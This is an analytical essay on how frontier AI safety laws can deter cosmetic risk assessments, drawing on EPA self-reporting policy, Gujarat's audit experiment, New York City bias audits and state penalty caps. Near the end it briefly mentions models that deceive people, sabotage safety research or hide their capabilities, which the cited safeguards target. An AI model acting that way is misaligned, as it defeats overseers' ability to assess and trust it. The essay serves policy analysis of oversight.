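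The company must find the breach through a systematic audit or compliance system, not through monitoring that the law already requires. It must report the breach within 21 days and before a regulator would probably have found it, and normally repair it within 60 days. It must also cooperate and prevent a recurrence. The policy excludes companies that committed the same or a closely related breach at the same site within three years, or as part of a pattern across several sites within five. It also excludes breaches that caused serious harm, may have created an imminent and substantial danger, or violated an order or settlement. If the company meets every condition except systematic discovery, the discount is 75%.

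The 21 days begin when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a breach may have occurred. EPA (2021) explained in its answers to common questions that the test is what a prudent person with the same information would have believed, so a manager cannot delay the start by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. The company can report that a breach "may have" occurred without admitting one. If it has the same equipment and operations elsewhere, it should report the possible breaches there too.

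The EPA's condition that firms discover their breaches voluntarily would cause trouble in an AI law. Under this condition, a factory that must measure its discharge gets no discount for a breach the measurement reveals. That is reasonable because the factory's effort to find breaches doesn't change the meter reading. An AI developer has much more control over how thoroughly it searches for problems in a compulsory assessment. A frontier AI law that copied the condition would deny the discount for most problems found through such assessments, including those found in Illinois's yearly audits.

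### Who comes forward, and with what

More than 10,000 companies and other organisations reported their own breaches at nearly 28,000 facilities between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA (2021). More than half were failures to report under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which covers hazardous chemicals. Critics of self-reporting programmes say companies report trivial breaches and keep quiet about serious ones.

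The EPA's figures give this objection some support. EHS Daily Advisor reported that the agency had refused a discount because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times among those 28,000 facilities. One case involved an evacuation and another an employee's death. Companies with breaches that bad seldom came forward, perhaps because they knew they would not qualify, or because regulators had already found out. But a missing chemical report can matter, since firefighters may need to know what is in a burning warehouse. Missing reports are also the breaches that a disclosure law exists to prevent.

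*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported their own breaches and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators shifted their attention to other firms, and the results suggest this was justified. However, an earlier version of the paper found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records and none among those with a history of problems. Self-reporting may therefore be a useful sign that a firm with a clean record is still complying, but a poor reason to trust a firm with a history of problems.

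Short and Toffel's earlier work on the Audit Policy also found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement. In a later study of hundreds of facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short concluded that watching firms did more than warning them to make such commitments meaningful. This leaves regulators with an awkward choice, because fewer inspections are part of the reward for firms that report themselves, but inspections help ensure that those firms keep the promises they make when they report.

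State environmental laws provide evidence on how generous a penalty discount should be. Some American states gave companies limited immunity for breaches they reported, some gave complete immunity, and many made audit reports inadmissible as evidence, a protection called privilege. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution and government inspections, while complete immunity raised both. They attribute the difference to companies having less reason to prevent a breach when reporting it lets them escape all punishment. States did not adopt these laws at random, so other policies may account for part of the pattern, but the pattern matches what the theory predicts.

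### Protecting auditors and honest mistakes

Outsiders who find faults may also need protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safe harbours for auditors and safety researchers, but not for developers that report on themselves. If an honest report lowers a developer's share price, the developer could sue an auditor who was paid only a modest fee. Researchers who probe a model for weaknesses risk losing their accounts, because the developer's terms of service may not distinguish them from people misusing the model.

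The proposal would protect both groups from lawsuits and account suspensions if they tested in good faith under disclosed rules, reported weaknesses responsibly and did not take or misuse sensitive information. They would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract, without waiting for a law. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

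Such a safe harbour would encourage developers to report their own faults, but only indirectly. More outside testing raises the chance that somebody else will find a fault, which makes it riskier for the developer to stay silent.

Brundage and colleagues are much warier of shielding developers from liability. They warn that a broad shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not plausibly have stopped.

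California's exception for false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds covers honest mistakes, but it does not protect a developer that admits a violation. The reasonable-grounds requirement matters because, if good faith were enough, a developer that had never tested its model could say it knew of no danger, while one that had tested and found a danger could not. A court that accepted weak grounds as reasonable would therefore reward developers for not testing.

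The exception does not help a developer that discovers it has broken its own safety framework and tells the state. Unlike the GDPR, the three state frontier laws do not require courts to consider self-reporting. A court might still be lenient, but lawyers could not promise that to a developer deciding whether to report.

### Keeping a safe harbour from becoming an amnesty

A legislature that wanted to add a discount for self-reporting to these laws could borrow most of the EPA's conditions, with some changes. The reporting deadline is essential because, without one, a firm could wait until an inspector arrived to report a breach and still get the discount. If the reduced fine were $1.9 million and the chance of an inspection 20%, the firm's expected fine would be $0.38 million.

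The discount should also depend on repair, but 60 days may be too short to retrain a model. The developer could restrict access at once and agree on a longer schedule for the permanent fix. A developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so in that case the law would have to accept other measures, such as warning users and correcting the next version.

Refusing the discount to repeat offenders stops a firm from treating the reduced fine as a routine expense. But it also gives a firm that has already reported one breach a reason to hide the next, since it would pay the full $10 million if it reported and an expected fine of only $2 million if it didn't. Closer supervision after the first report can correct this. If supervision raises the chance of discovery to 50% and the fine for a second breach is $20 million, the expected fine for hiding it is $10 million, so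 the firm would still have reason to report in return for a reduced fine of $8 million. The law should count the same fault in a successor model as a repeat, because otherwise a developer could claim the discount again with each release.

I would not copy the EPA's exclusion for imminent danger. It would deny the discount to a developer that reports its model can help someone make a weapon, which is exactly the kind of finding the public needs reported. The law can instead deny the discount once serious harm has occurred, when the authorities will probably investigate anyway.

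The penalty for hiding a fault should be higher than the penalty for the fault itself, but this can again give firms a reason not to look for faults. In the example with $5 million of damages, suppose the fine is $25 million for a firm that hid a fault and $10 million for one that did not know about it. If the model has a fault, a firm that never looked expects to pay $3 million. A firm that looked pays $5 million if it reports the fault and expects to pay $6 million if it hides it.

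A separate penalty for skipping required tests would close this gap. If the invented developer's $4 million assessment has a 50% chance of finding a fault, and the authority has a 20% chance of discovering that the developer skipped it, that penalty would have to exceed $25 million, on top of the ordinary fine for any fault. The authority must then be able to tell a developer that skipped a test from one that ran it and missed the fault. It could require developers to file a test plan before they start and keep the raw results, so that an inspector can compare the two.

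## Checking that an audit is real

An inspector who has a developer's test plan and raw results must still judge whether the tests could have found a serious fault. That judgment largely determines s, the chance that the authority punishes cosmetic work. If s is close to zero, no form of penalty gives developers a reason to choose real assessment over cosmetic work. American courts have faced a similar problem for decades in discrimination and corporate misconduct cases, and have often settled for checking that a company had the right procedures.

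### Why firms supply what courts reward

Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, showed that many branches of American law, including environmental, securities, health care and employment law, reduce or remove a company's liability if it can demonstrate an "effective" internal compliance structure. Such a structure might include a code of conduct, a training course and a complaints hotline. Krawiec found little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they don't, and concluded that they may largely be window dressing.

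A court can easily see whether a company has a hotline, but not whether callers get help. If simply having a hotline earns the company a lighter penalty, a useless one lowers the penalty as much as a good one and costs less to run.

Lauren Edelman's research, on which Waldman drew, helps explain why judges accept these structures. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, describes "legal endogeneity", in which companies' own practices shape what judges regard as obeying the law. Companies came to treat grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies as signs of compliance, and courts later did the same. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because a personnel manager can sincerely believe in a policy and a judge can notice that every well-run company seems to have one.

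*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) tested the idea on a representative sample of federal court opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges treated the existence of procedures as evidence against discrimination without examining how they worked. Part of this link could come from judges who already favoured the employer and cited its policies as an extra reason. The result therefore doesn't show how many cases the judges got wrong, but it does suggest that procedures help employers in court whether or not they work.

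A published safety framework, a chief risk officer or an annual audit could easily become the same kind of symbol for an AI developer. An outside audit should be less prone to this than a hotline, because the auditor is supposed to check what the developer does in practice, not just what procedures it has. Whether auditors do so depends on who hires them and what happens if they are wrong.

### How factory auditors in Gujarat became more honest

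In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed specified scientific degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report.

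Auditors and factories told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a factory could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The average price was about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

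Working with the state regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the terms of the audit:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
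- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had engineers recheck some of the other plants, which had kept the old system. The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants as just within the limit (75% to 100% of it) and only 7% as above it. The engineers found 19% just within the limit and 59% above it. The auditors had apparently been making up readings that were low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

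Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new terms cut that share by about 80%. The published figures also give a rough estimate of how often audits revealed readings over the limit. Under the old system, rechecks put 44% of readings over the limit and auditors reported 16%, so audits revealed about 35% of the excess readings. Under the new terms, they revealed about 86%. These are net figures, because auditors can also report a reading as over the limit when it wasn't.

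Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new terms applied. Replacing worse auditors with better ones therefore can't fully explain the difference.

The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely in waste water and among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under 50%. Only the worst polluters were likely to face these penalties after an honest report, and they were the ones that cleaned up. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and it falls to 0.11 if the highest 1%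 of readings are capped.

### Why the parts of the reform need each other

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of each. There is some evidence that the accuracy pay helped, because reported pollution jumped at the treated plants just when it began. But Duflo and colleagues argue that most of the changes would do little alone. An auditor chosen by its client still profits from a reputation for leniency, even if somebody rechecks its work. An auditor assigned by the state but paid too little will skip the measurements. And higher pay without rechecks gives auditors no more reason to report accurately.

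The penalty needed to keep an auditor honest can depend heavily on who chooses the auditor. Suppose, as an invented example, that an auditor expects to lose $1.5 million in future profits if it reports a serious problem, because this client and others will go elsewhere. It could also save $0.1 million by skimping on the work. If there is a 20% chance that a recheck will expose a false report, the penalty for a false report must exceed $8 million to make honest reporting more profitable. If the state assigns the auditor, an honest report loses it no future business, and a penalty above $0.5 million is enough.

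The reform seems to have been cheap. Duflo and colleagues put its cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers doing the rechecks might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

### Random checks and targeted ones

In a concurrent experiment, the same team doubled the rate at which the regulator's own staff inspected some plants and assigned the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly.

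The extra inspectors may have been visiting the wrong plants, since random visits found fewer extreme violators than visits the regulator chose. Half the plants normally received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In a simulation based on the experiment, the regulator's targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the regulator still had poor information about pollution, and according to the model, better monitoring would reduce emissions.

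Random rechecks helped with the auditors because any of them might be lying, and none could know whether they would be checked. A random visit to a clean factory achieves much less. An AI authority could therefore recheck a random sample of audits, which would also let it estimate how common bad ones are. It could send its other inspectors wherever a complaint, an incident or an odd result suggests a problem.

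The parallel is weaker for AI safety assessments because a second engineer has no measurement to repeat. Bias audits of hiring software do produce numbers, but they still leave a lot of room for audits that check little of substance.

### What 116 bias audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected every audit they could find under New York City's Local Law 144 between July 2023 and November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit.

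For a tool that selects candidates, the law requires an impact ratio for each group, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Gerchick and colleagues give the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is:

0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

That is exactly on the line drawn by the four-fifths rule.

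The calculation covers only applicants whose sex or race the auditor knows. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than not. The auditor has to state how many people were left out but can otherwise ignore them.

Suppose another tool selects 50 of 100 men and 44 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.88. A further 30 applicants did not state their sex. The table shows the ratio under different assumptions about them.

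| The 30 unknown applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| All women, 15 selected | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| All women, 6 selected | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| All women, none selected | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 15 men, 6 selected; 15 women, none selected | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

The published figure looks safe, yet the true one could easily be on the wrong side of the line. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the widest possible range for each group. If a group has n known applicants, k of them selected, and x applicants are missing from the data, the group's true selection rate lies between:

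k / (n + x) and (k + x) / (n + x)

The lower figure assumes that all the missing applicants belonged to the group and that the tool rejected every one. On that assumption, which they accept is unlikely, 70% of the impact ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants were instead split between groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% might have been below 0.8. They would require auditors to publish such ranges, along with the selection rate for applicants whose group is unknown. Employers already have that rate, and it would often narrow the range.

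The source of the data can be an even bigger problem. The law lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes little or none of its own hiring data. Reports from the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington seemed to share results from the same analyses of tools sold by HireVue. A reader usually couldn't tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it. This matters because employers use the same tool differently. For example, one may interview half its applicants while another interviews a tenth.

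If there are too few real records, the auditor can use test data. About 16% of the reports did. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another every group had exactly the same selection rate. Random scores show almost no bias whatever the tool does to real people, so an audit based on them couldn't have found a problem.

For tools that score applicants, the law requires reporting the share of each group that scored above the median, but few employers use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above it. The impact ratio is a seemingly perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, 14 men and 6 women, the ratio at the actual cutoff is 0.06/0.14, or 0.43.

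More than half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. This weakens the suspicion, raised in the earlier Cornell study, that employers publish only good results, although each audit reports many ratios, so a single low one is not rare. Auditors and vendors were often less careful when describing the results. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

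Only a few of these faults broke the city's rules. This is a worse problem for a drafter than a low fine, because an authority can't punish an employer for an uninformative audit that meets the legal standard. For that employer, s is zero however large the penalty. Raising the fine would lead more employers to buy the same uninformative audits.

### How much an AI safety audit can establish

Frontier developers have no prescribed ratio to report, and outsiders need a way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels apply to the audit rather than the model, so even a dangerous model could receive a very thorough audit.

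At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered this the best that existing practice had achieved and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They wanted the leading developers to soon reach AAL-2, which requires more access to confidential information, relies less on what the company says, and covers the company as a whole.

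The top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any material deception by the company. Below that, an auditor might miss a determined fraud. A statute that requires only "an audit" doesn't specify a level, and a developer with a choice will probably find AAL-1 cheaper and less intrusive.

The levels address several of the weaknesses in the bias audits. An auditor who looks at the whole company can ask about models that only its own staff use, which may be dangerous even if no customer uses them. Brundage and colleagues also propose that a finding should lapse when its assumptions stop being true, for example because the developer has changed the model. Otherwise, a yearly report can go out of date within weeks. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, which could gain from a law requiring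 more audits. The paper's claim that the highest levels are out of reach is easier to believe because it goes against that interest.

### What developers have promised

An auditor also needs a standard, and under the state frontier laws much of it comes from the developer's own safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

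A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so a large part of the gap was not due to ignorance of how to do better. Low scores were still to be expected, because the industry is young and the criteria are demanding.

The frameworks' wording matters most for an auditor. Many said that the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an auditor to find a breach. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" without tying them to a measurement. Some companies judged their risk relative to their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaching its framework.

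Internal checks were weak as well. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

These scores measure documents, and a company may do more than it promises. Lawyers have a reason to keep the promises modest, because California and Illinois can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. The method also gives credit for making a commitment without judging its quality. If regulators or investors started to rely on such scores, a developer could improve its score by adding paragraphs, which is the process Edelman described. Companies have also revised their frameworks since the assessment was made a year ago. OpenAI, for example, published a new one in May 2026 designed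 to match the three state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

### Illinois's audit compared with Gujarat's

Latham & Watkins note that the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit duty starts a year later. The table compares the law's audit clauses with the reformed terms in Gujarat.

| Question | Gujarat's reformed audits | Illinois |
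|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The developer, at a fee that can't depend on the result |
| Who rechecks the work? | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Nobody |
| What does an accurate auditor gain? | Higher pay in the second year | Nothing under the Act |
| What does an inaccurate auditor risk? | Lower pay, and the loss of its certificate | No penalty under the Act |

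On all five points, Illinois is closer to the old Gujarat system, in which auditors hid most of the excess pollution. Illinois also lacks some safeguards that Gujarat had, though they failed there. The state does not certify auditors, so it cannot withdraw a certificate, and a developer can keep the same auditor indefinitely. The ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different auditor the next year.

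That threat could be stronger in AI than it was in Gujarat. There were hundreds of factories in Gujarat, but only a few companies train models above the law's threshold. An audit firm that lost one of these companies as a client might lose a large part of its income.

The Act's rules on access are better, because the Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to all the materials they reasonably need. The developer can make auditors read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes, which protects secrets but makes it harder to check the auditor's work later.

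The auditor only has to decide whether the developer "substantially complied" with one section of the Act, which covers the safety framework, the transparency reports and false statements. The audit need not cover the duty to tell the state about safety incidents, which is in another section, and the auditor does not have to test a model. A developer that followed a vague framework could receive a clean report, even from an auditor who did the job properly.

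One clause requires the auditor, when assessing internal controls, to check whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power. An auditor could do this thoroughly, by asking who can stop a release and whether they ever have, or superficially, by copying the organisation chart.

The developer has 30 days to publish the redacted report and a summary. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also get a redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may not see the most important passages unless they obtain them in an investigation. The report must set out the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Unlike Gujarat's audits, which went to the regulator, these reports will be public, so outside researchers will be able to compare them and criticise the weak ones. That gives auditors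 who care about their reputation some reason to be thorough.

But a developer has reasons to prefer a lenient auditor. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in the process. Illinois can fine a developer for not having the audit done, but it does not list a lenient audit as a breach. The Attorney General could argue that an audit below generally accepted standards is not the audit the Act requires, but that will be difficult while standards for auditing frontier AI are at an early stage.

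The legislature has a year to fix some of this before the first audits. It could have the state keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each developer, and pay them from a fund that developers pay into. Yearly rotation would probably be a mistake, since a new team needs months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work like this. Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. It would resemble the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002.

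Rechecking an AI audit is harder than rechecking a factory audit, but it is possible. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests and see whether it reached the same conclusions. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical scheme in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, this would mean hiding a known fault in a copy of the model and giving that copy to the auditor. If the auditor missed it, the authority would have direct evidence that the audit could not find that kind of fault.

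### Signs that an assessment is real

An authority without such tests has to rely on indirect signs. The signs in this table are more likely to appear after a real assessment than a cosmetic one, but a firm that knows what inspectors look for can fake them.

| Sign | How a firm could fake it | What could expose the fake |
|---|---|---|
| A finding delayed or changed a release | Blame the tests for a delay that had another cause, or announce an early date in order to miss it | Internal schedules from before the test |
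| The firm set its pass mark before testing | Run the tests privately first, then choose a mark the model will pass | Computer logs of every test run |
| The auditor has reported serious problems at other clients | Hire an auditor that reports many trivial faults | Whether any of its findings cost a client money or time |
| The audit covers the version and data actually in use | Change the model or its settings after the audit | Version records, and an audit that lapses when the model changes |
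| A second team got the same results | Choose which tests the second team repeats | An authority that picks the sample itself |
| A safety officer has stopped something | Let the officer veto a minor product nobody wanted | Recommendations the officer made about major models, and who overruled them |
| The report states what the auditor could not examine | Add a standard page of limitations to every report | Whether the report estimates how far each gap could change the result |

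Some of the signs cost more to fake than others. A company can appoint a safety officer in an afternoon, but holding back a finished model for two months could lose it hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. It is unlikely to do that for show unless it would have waited anyway. An inspector who hears about a delay should therefore check whether anything else was late at the time, such as the computer chips needed to serve customers.

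A developer whose models are safe may have no delays to show, even if its assessments are excellent. If an authority treated every clean record as suspicious, developers would learn to produce one harmless finding and one short delay for each release. The authority can instead ask the developer which result would have stopped the release. It can then look for documents dated before the test which show that the people in charge had agreed to act on that result.

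## Judging the penalties in current frontier AI laws

Evidence that a developer ignored its own rule for stopping a release helps an authority only if the law penalises ignoring it. California's SB 53 penalises this if the developer put the rule in its published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, from January 2028. The EU requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks whatever they have promised, and it allows much larger fines than the state laws do.

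### What each law penalises

California's penalty clause, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers four breaches. A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it:

- fails to publish or submit a required document that complies with the law
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance
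- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to follow its own safety framework.

A careless assessment is not among the violations that SB 53 penalizes. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. They only have to explain whether and how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A developer that published a thin framework, followed it and described it honestly would owe no penalty, however little it knew about its model.

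Illinois's law largely copies those of California and New York, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois added a yearly audit, and a developer that skips it can face a financial penalty. The law also lets a developer follow a designated federal standard in place of the matching state rules, but any failure to meet that standard then violates state law.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act reaches further, because it lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the Act. For the riskiest models, those duties include assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so the Commission could penalise a cosmetic assessment directly, while an American attorney general would have to find a broken promise or a false statement. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order to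 reduce a risk.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1m per violation | Attorney General, in court | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | Attorney General, in court | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | Attorney General, in court | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
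| EU AI Act, Article 101 | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The leading developers replace their models often, which makes this grace period less important.

New York and Illinois also charge $1,000 a day when a developer fails to file or correct its disclosure statement. A developer would owe $1 million only after ignoring the duty for almost three years. The charge may still work as a reminder, since filing the statement costs very little.

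### How California and New York cut their maximums

SB 53 was narrower than an earlier bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Assembly committee described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

Legislators then weakened it again. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm.

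The committee's only stated reason for the whole list was "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, and others, including TechNet, opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. This explains why the penalty fell, but it doesn't show that $1 million is enough.

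New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that cut both figures by 90%. Hochul presented the amended law as building on California's to give the two states a common benchmark. Sharing rules on frameworks and incident reports saves developers some legal work, but the states could have done that and still set different fines.

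### What the maximums mean for developers of different sizes

For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of revenue and a $3 million fine is about 0.6%. Those shares are within or near the range of the largest GDPR fines, but they shrink as revenue grows because the maximum fines are fixed.

ChatGPT alone was reported in 2026 to bring OpenAI $2 billion a month, or about $24 billion a year. A $1 million fine is about 0.004% of that, or 22 minutes of revenue, and a $3 million fine is a little over an hour's worth. A fine at the EU's 3% rate would be $720 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum EU fine for Alphabet at more than €9 billion. A $1 million fine would be roughly 0.0003% of Alphabet's revenue.

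The hypothetical developer with $600 million in revenue saves $3.8 million by doing cosmetic work, so we can compare the maximum penalties with that saving. The table includes the penalty amounts that California and New York abandoned.

| Maximum fine | Share of revenue | Expected cost of cosmetic work at a 5% chance of punishment | Chance of punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m (all three states, first violation) | 0.17% | $0.25m | No chance is high enough |
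| $3m (New York and Illinois, later violations) | 0.5% | $0.35m | No chance is high enough |
| $10m (earlier maximum in California, and in New York for a first violation) | 1.7% | $0.7m | 38% |
| $18m (EU, at 3%) | 3% | $1.1m | 21% |
| $30m (earlier New York maximum for later violations) | 5% | $1.7m | 13% |

The cuts therefore took away California's option of deterring cosmetic work by investing in very good inspectors. That could have worked with a $10 million maximum, but with a $1 million maximum the developer comes out ahead even if the state catches it every time.

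A court might raise the total by counting many violations, but it would need to find 76 at $1 million each to reach the $76 million required at a 5% chance of punishment. Under the New York and Illinois amounts, it would need 26 if every violation after the first counted as a repeat. Attorneys general could also raise the total by suing in all three states over the same broken framework. From 2028, a first violation in each state would cost at most $3 million altogether, still less than the saving from cosmetic work. If New York and Illinois both treated the violation as a repeat, the total would be $7 million, which would deter cosmetic work if the chance of paying it all were above 54%.

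If the Commission fined AI developers 0.1% to 1% of turnover, as has been typical in the largest GDPR cases, this developer would pay between $0.6 million and $6 million, well below the $18 million maximum. Even with a $6 million fine, the Commission would have to catch 63% of cosmetic assessments to deter them.

Larger developers also save more by doing cosmetic work instead of a proper assessment. Suppose a larger developer earns $10 million a day from each new model, and a proper assessment would delay the next one by a week. If it never recovers those sales, the delay costs $70 million. California's maximum fine equals less than two and a half hours of those lost sales. A $720 million fine would outweigh the loss if the chance of paying it were above about 10%. For companies of this size, whether a fine can influence the decision depends on whether it is a fixed sum or a percentage.

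### Enforcing a developer's own promises

SB 53 usefully made developers' frameworks binding. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had deceived customers. Now the Attorney General can seek a penalty for the breach itself, without having to find anyone the promise misled.

But each developer writes the promises that the state will hold it to. The following invented examples all concern the same precaution, and only the first would give a prosecutor much basis for a case.

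| Wording in the framework | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|
| "We will not release a model until an outside team has repeated our hacking tests." | A release date, and no results from an outside team |
| "We will arrange outside tests where appropriate." | Evidence that tests were appropriate, by a standard the developer never stated |
| "We may consider outside tests." | Nothing |

The developer that takes on the most demanding duty runs the greatest legal risk, even though it may be the safest company of the three. SB 53 requires every framework to cover certain topics, including the use of outside testers, but a developer can still choose the third wording. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers had done so before the law existed.

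A developer can also change a promise that has become inconvenient, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law does not require it to wait before releasing a model under the changed promise, so the public might learn about the change after the release it permitted. Requiring developers to give notice before a weaker promise takes effect, except for urgent security fixes, would prevent this.

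### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). At that level, the framework called for safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

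OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work independently for extended periods. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model.

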